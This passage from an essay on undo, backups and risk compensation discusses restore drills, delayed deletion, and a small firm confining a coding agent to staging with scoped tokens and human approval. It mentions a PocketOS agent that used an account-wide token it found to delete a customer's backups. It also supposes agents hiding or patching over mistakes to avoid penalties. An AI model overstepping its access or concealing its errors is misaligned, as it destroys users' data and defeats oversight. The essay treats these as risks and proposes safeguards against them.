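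On 2 October 2026, the interior ministry announced that it would run its 76 most important systems at two centres at once, so that staff could restore them within an hour. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*, the ministry plans to copy 121 Daejeon systems to Gongju in real time by mid-2027, and to have recovery arrangements for stored data at its Daejeon, Daegu and Gwangju centres by the end of 2027. Until then, some of these systems may still be exposed to another fire.

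### How the Strasbourg fire could show whether trust replaced other copies

None of these cases shows that a false belief about backups made people less careful, because nobody compared the people involved with similar people who believed otherwise. The Strasbourg fire would allow such a comparison, since it affected thousands of customers on the same night for reasons unrelated to how careful they were, and many then had to rebuild from whatever copies they had.

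A researcher could ask the owners of servers in SBG2 whether they had bought OVH's backup, where they thought it was, and how old their own newest copy was on the night of the fire. The researcher could then compare buyers who thought their backup was in another building with buyers who knew it was in the same one. Comparing buyers with non-buyers could mislead, since cautious firms are more likely both to buy a backup and to make their own. If the buyers who thought their backup was in another building had much older copies of their own, this would suggest that trust in the remote backup had replaced other precautions.

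People's memories of what they believed in 2021 are unreliable, and a firm suing OVH has a reason to say it was misled. The researcher could instead look for emails and recovery plans written before the fire. The age of a firm's own copies is easier to establish, because the files it rebuilt from are usually dated.

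## Ways to keep the benefit of undo and limit the carelessness

Removing undo would stop people relying on it but could also make their work worse. The Yahoo! Pipes students did better work with saved versions, and people in the map task built better networks when they could take back a road. More promising remedies keep undo and prevent the harm that boldness can cause. This harm can arise in three ways, and no single remedy deals with them all. People may also act boldly when undo can't reverse the action, the restore may fail when they need it, or their mistakes may harm somebody else.

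### Showing what cannot be undone

A program can tell a user, just before she acts, whether she will be able to reverse the action, how completely, and until when. She can then be bold where mistakes are easy to undo and careful where they aren't, like the Photoshop users who copied their files because they knew the history was short. The notice mainly keeps users from being as bold with permanent actions as they are with reversible ones, but it also corrects false beliefs about what a restore covers.

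Railway had this information but didn't show it when customers acted. It emailed a restore link to customers who deleted a volume on its website, but customers who deleted one from a program, as antjanlaban did, were warned only in the documentation that they couldn't get it back. Google's storage service has a similar problem. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, a user can restore a deleted bucket (a container for files) together with its contents on the website, but restoring it from the command line brings back an empty bucket, and the user has to restore the files separately. One line of output, such as "The bucket is back, but its 40,000 files are not", would be enough to warn the user.

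When an agent stops partway through a task, Bhatia and Neuman want it to give the user a short summary of what it has finished, what it has undone, what is still pending and what can't be reversed. If stopping would cause a permanent loss, they would let the user decide first. The woman renting a flat could then have chosen between losing her deposit and handing over her bank history, instead of having the security monitor choose for her.

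The best evidence for marking permanent actions comes from the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which several agents guessed less often when a tool's description said that its action was permanent. Nobody seems to have tested this on people. Warnings also use up people's attention, and Bhatia and Neuman cite research showing that people often ignore security warnings. So if an agent takes 200 steps and three of them are permanent, it should warn the user only three times. That requires developers to classify every action correctly, and some labels on agents' tools make them look more reversible than they are.

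### Testing restores on a schedule

In a restore drill, somebody restores a backup to a temporary location and checks that it works. The Center for Internet Security's standard requires firms to do this for a sample of their backups at least every three months. A firm whose last test is older than that fails outright. Otherwise, its score is the share of sampled restores that worked.

Drills help because they shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed. If a backup breaks b times a year, and the owner tests it every T years and immediately repairs any fault she finds, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is roughly bT/2. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, where the backup breaks once in five years and the owner needs it once in five years.

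| Time between drills | Chance that the backup is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| No drills | 1 in 2 |
| One year | 1 in 11 |
| Three months | 1 in 40 |
| One month | 1 in 120 |

In this example, quarterly drills prevent about one failed restore every ten years. If each drill takes half a day, the drills are worthwhile for any firm that would lose more than about 21 days' work in a failed restore.

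A restore drill should end with someone opening the restored database and counting the customer records. CIS assumes that the firm knows what a working backup looks like, but Railway's staff called the dental website's backups intact although they had never contained the customer's records. The drill must also test enough backups. If a tenth of a firm's backups are broken, a sample of 10 has a 35 per cent chance of including none of the broken ones, and a sample of 30 has a 4 per cent chance. Restoring a single file is an even weaker test. SecurityBrief UK reports the view of Keepit, a backup company, that such restores give administrators practice but don't prove that a business could recover from a large incident.

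The firm should then show the result to the people who rely on the backup. To decide how much risk to take, they need to know when a restore last succeeded and what it brought back, for example "Whole database restored on 3 September in four hours". CIS counts the time since the last test, whether or not it succeeded, so a firm whose restores all failed yesterday has met the deadline, although its score is zero.

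Firms seem to need a schedule for testing their recovery plans, because confidence and bad news don't prompt them to test. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) describes a Keepit survey of more than 300 IT decision-makers, in which 94 per cent were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents but only 32 per cent tested the plans monthly. In the same survey, 52 per cent had doubts about whether the plans covered AI agents, so at least 46 per cent were both confident and doubtful. Keepit also checked whether restores became more common after three widely reported events, including the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and found no increase. Its customers may not have lost data in those events, but few seem to have responded by checking their backups.

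There is little evidence on how much drills improve real recoveries. Compare the Cloud describes a 2026 survey, commissioned by Veeam, in which testing recovery was one of four practices associated with better results after ransomware attacks. But the survey also found that 40 per cent of firms with growing security budgets recovered all their data, compared with 16 per cent of those with flat budgets. Firms that run drills may do better because they spend more on security overall.

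In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues examined attacks from 2019 to 2022 that victims reported to the Dutch police or took to an incident response company. Of the 287 victims with backups, 122 could restore everything, 87 could restore part and 78 could restore nothing. Eleven per cent of the victims who could restore everything paid the ransom, compared with 58 per cent of those who could restore nothing and 27 per cent of those who never had a backup.

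That last comparison is what we would expect if trust in a backup had led firms to prepare less for losing their data. However, Meurs and colleagues suggest that firms with valuable data are more likely to keep backups, and such firms would also have more reason to pay. Attackers also look for and delete backups, so restores after ordinary accidents probably succeed more often. The study didn't record which firms had run drills.

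### Keeping a copy that no single event can destroy

To find out whether one event could destroy both the data and the backup, the owner can list everything that could destroy each copy, such as a fire in its building, a stolen password, a mistake by the provider or a blocked account, and look for causes that appear on both lists. Encryption keys are easy to overlook. According to *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, an attacker can make a backup unusable by deleting its key, without deleting the backup itself. The centre suggests that firms keep a copy of the key on paper, for example in a safe.

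NCSC also recommends that no customer account, whether a person or a program uses it, be able to delete backups. In the rare case that a backup must be deleted before it expires, the customer and the provider would use a separate channel agreed in advance. Under this rule, PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the customer's backups with the token it found.

Backups should also expire after a fixed time, not after a fixed number of newer ones. Otherwise an attacker can displace every good backup by creating many corrupted ones, and a malfunctioning agent could do the same by accident. If a system keeps only the latest 100 versions, an agent that saves a bad version every minute will replace every good one within two hours.

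The evidence for separate copies comes mainly from individual cases, such as the backups that survived at UniSuper. Separate copies can be expensive, as the South Korean government's plans show, though the cost is modest for a small firm with one database. A distant copy may also be older than a local one and slower to restore. CIS expects even the smallest firms to keep an isolated copy but exempts them from restore drills. That seems a mistake, because a small firm may have nobody responsible for noticing that the copy has stopped working.

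### Delaying deletion

If undo has already made people or agents bolder about deleting things, a system can limit the damage by delaying deletions, as a trash can does, without requiring anyone to behave differently. *SRE book notes*, which summarizes Google's *Data Integrity* chapter in a handbook for engineers, lists delayed deletion as the first layer of defence, ahead of backups. An email program can similarly hold each message for half a minute before sending it.

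The delay before a deletion becomes permanent must be long enough for someone to notice the loss and finish the restore. Google Cloud keeps deleted files for seven days by default. Its *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024) estimates that restoring a billion files can take four days, so a customer with that many would have only three days to notice. Railway's delay is 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before a firm that closes for the weekend reopens.

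NCSC therefore considers a delay useful only if the system also sends an alert that will arrive even when the firm's own systems are down. GitLab's warnings about its backups never arrived. For a small firm, NCSC suggests an automatic email to a shared mailbox that somebody monitors.

Delayed deletion has drawbacks too. Google Cloud charges for storing deleted files, and a user who deletes data to free up space doesn't get the space back immediately. *Soft deletes and data retention* summarises a 2021 essay in which Brandur Leach argues that, for most applications, hiding deleted records isn't worth the trouble. A programmer who forgets to filter them out may expose them, and a company that keeps data after a customer has asked for it to be erased may break privacy law. These objections are stronger when a company hides records in a live database indefinitely than when it keeps a deleted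 disk for a week.

### Confirming a large undo

Dix and colleagues suggest that the program ask for confirmation after a large undo, before a new edit makes it permanent. This is meant to prevent accidents like that of the Word 6 user who lost her work by touching the space bar. The confirmation could be a dialogue box or a "this is it" button, placed where nobody would press it by accident. A dialogue box would need careful design, because in many programs the space bar presses the selected button, so another accidental touch might answer it.

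Confirmation matters more when several people share the data, since a restore may erase a colleague's later work. The program could list what the restore would remove, for example "14 changes by Priya since Tuesday". It could also save the current state first, so the user could reverse the restore. Cursor's dialogue box promised this, but one user reported that it didn't work.

To keep confirmations rare, a program might ask for one only when an undo covers more than 20 steps or affects someone else's work. Dix and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

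### Recording rollbacks and charging for them

The remedies so far do little about harm to others. Bhatia and Neuman propose that each automatic recovery should permanently lower the responsible agent's reputation score, even if the recovery worked perfectly. Other systems could then trust that agent less. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses.

The comparison with aviation supports keeping records more than it supports penalties, because pilots would report less if each report counted against them. NASA removes names from the safety reports it collects, and the US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

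An agent or its developer could likewise avoid a penalty by leaving a mistake in place, patching over it or not mentioning it. This is a realistic worry because some agents in Malenfant's game followed their payoffs almost exactly. A penalty for every rollback would also discourage the trial and error that makes undo useful.

A count of rollbacks can also mislead. An agent with 20 rollbacks in 1,000 tasks is more reliable than one with 5 in 50, but would score lower. It can also be unclear which agent to blame. Bhatia and Neuman write at one point that the penalty should fall on the agent that "initiated the failure" and at another that it should fall on the "upstream agent", which delegated the work. These are different agents in their own example, where the user's assistant delegated a task to the letting agency's agent, which demanded too much data.

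Insurers have long dealt with a similar problem. Trout lists their methods, which include monitoring customers, adjusting premiums to each customer's risk, refusing some claims and requiring customers to pay part of each loss. With a deductible, the customer pays the first part of a loss. A deductible has a definite size, unlike a permanent mark on a reputation, so an insurer can set it high enough to encourage care without discouraging every risk.

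The best charge for a mistake is the cost it imposes on others, as the earlier example of the designer shows. Undo left her and her colleague three hours a month worse off between them. If she had to repay the hour he loses to each mistake by doing some of his work, her best choice would fall from 16 mistakes a month to 4, and the two of them would be five hours a month better off than without undo. If she had to repay nine hours for each mistake, she would become so cautious that they would be slightly worse off than without undo.

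The charge must fall on someone who can respond to it, which for an agent is usually the developer or the team that decides how cautious it should be. Mistakes that the agent reverses in its own test environment, without affecting anyone else, should carry no charge. The charge should be higher for a mistake that somebody else discovers than for one the agent reports itself. Insurers' experience gives some reason for doubt, however. Trout notes that critics accuse some insurers of helping customers to hide information or merely tick boxes.

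### Whether to hide the undo

A company could avoid risk compensation by keeping its backups secret, since Hedlund's first condition is that people notice the protection, but users would lose the benefits of trying things. The copy editor, the analyst and the designer all gained more from an undo they knew about than they would have from someone quietly reversing their mistakes.

Secrecy can also do harm after an accident. PocketOS's customers spent a weekend rebuilding bookings partly because nobody could tell them that Railway had another copy. The case for secrecy is stronger for a last-resort backup than for an everyday undo, because people have little to learn from trying things that could ruin the firm. Even then, the people responsible for recovery need to know that the backup exists and what it covers.

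A successful backup drill will probably make people bolder if they hear about it. But finding and fixing faults during the drill also makes the backup more reliable, which justifies their greater confidence. The danger is a drill that raises confidence more than reliability, such as restoring a single file and announcing that the backups work. Overconfidence is less likely if the announcement also lists what the drill didn't cover, such as sent emails.

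### A small firm with a coding agent

Suppose a four-person firm lets a coding agent work on its booking website for physiotherapists. The agent works only on a staging copy, which contains invented customers and can't send real emails or take payments. The agent may delete or break anything there, and nobody counts its rollbacks.

A staging copy gives little protection if the agent can find a token for the live system, as happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it, such as staging. The token at PocketOS covered the whole account, partly because the creation process didn't make this choice obvious. The booking firm therefore gives its agent a token for staging only and removes all other tokens from the files the agent can read.

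Changes reach the live site only when one of the four approves them. The approver sees a list of the changes, with a warning beside any she couldn't reverse, such as an email to 300 patients. The host holds deleted live data for seven days and sends alerts to a mailbox that two people read on their phones. Every night the firm also copies the live database to another provider, using an account that neither the agent nor the host can access.

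Every Monday, a script rebuilds the staging copy from that separate backup, replaces the patients' details with invented ones and compares the number of bookings with the live site. Each rebuild is also a restore drill. If the backup breaks, the agent has nowhere to work on Monday morning, so somebody soon notices. With weekly drills, the backup in the earlier example would be broken only about 1 time in 500 when the firm needed it.

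Suppose the agent used to work directly on the live site, where it made 10 bad changes a month, one of them permanent. In staging it works more boldly and makes 40. The person approving changes catches 36, so four reach the live site. If reverting the code can't fix one in ten of these, and delayed deletion or the backup rescues half of those, the firm suffers a permanent loss about once every five months instead of every month.

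The result depends heavily on the person who approves the changes. If she relaxes because of these safeguards and catches only half of the bad changes, 20 reach the live site each month and the firm is back to one permanent loss a month. The firm could check for this by occasionally planting a harmless fault among the changes and recording whether she finds it.
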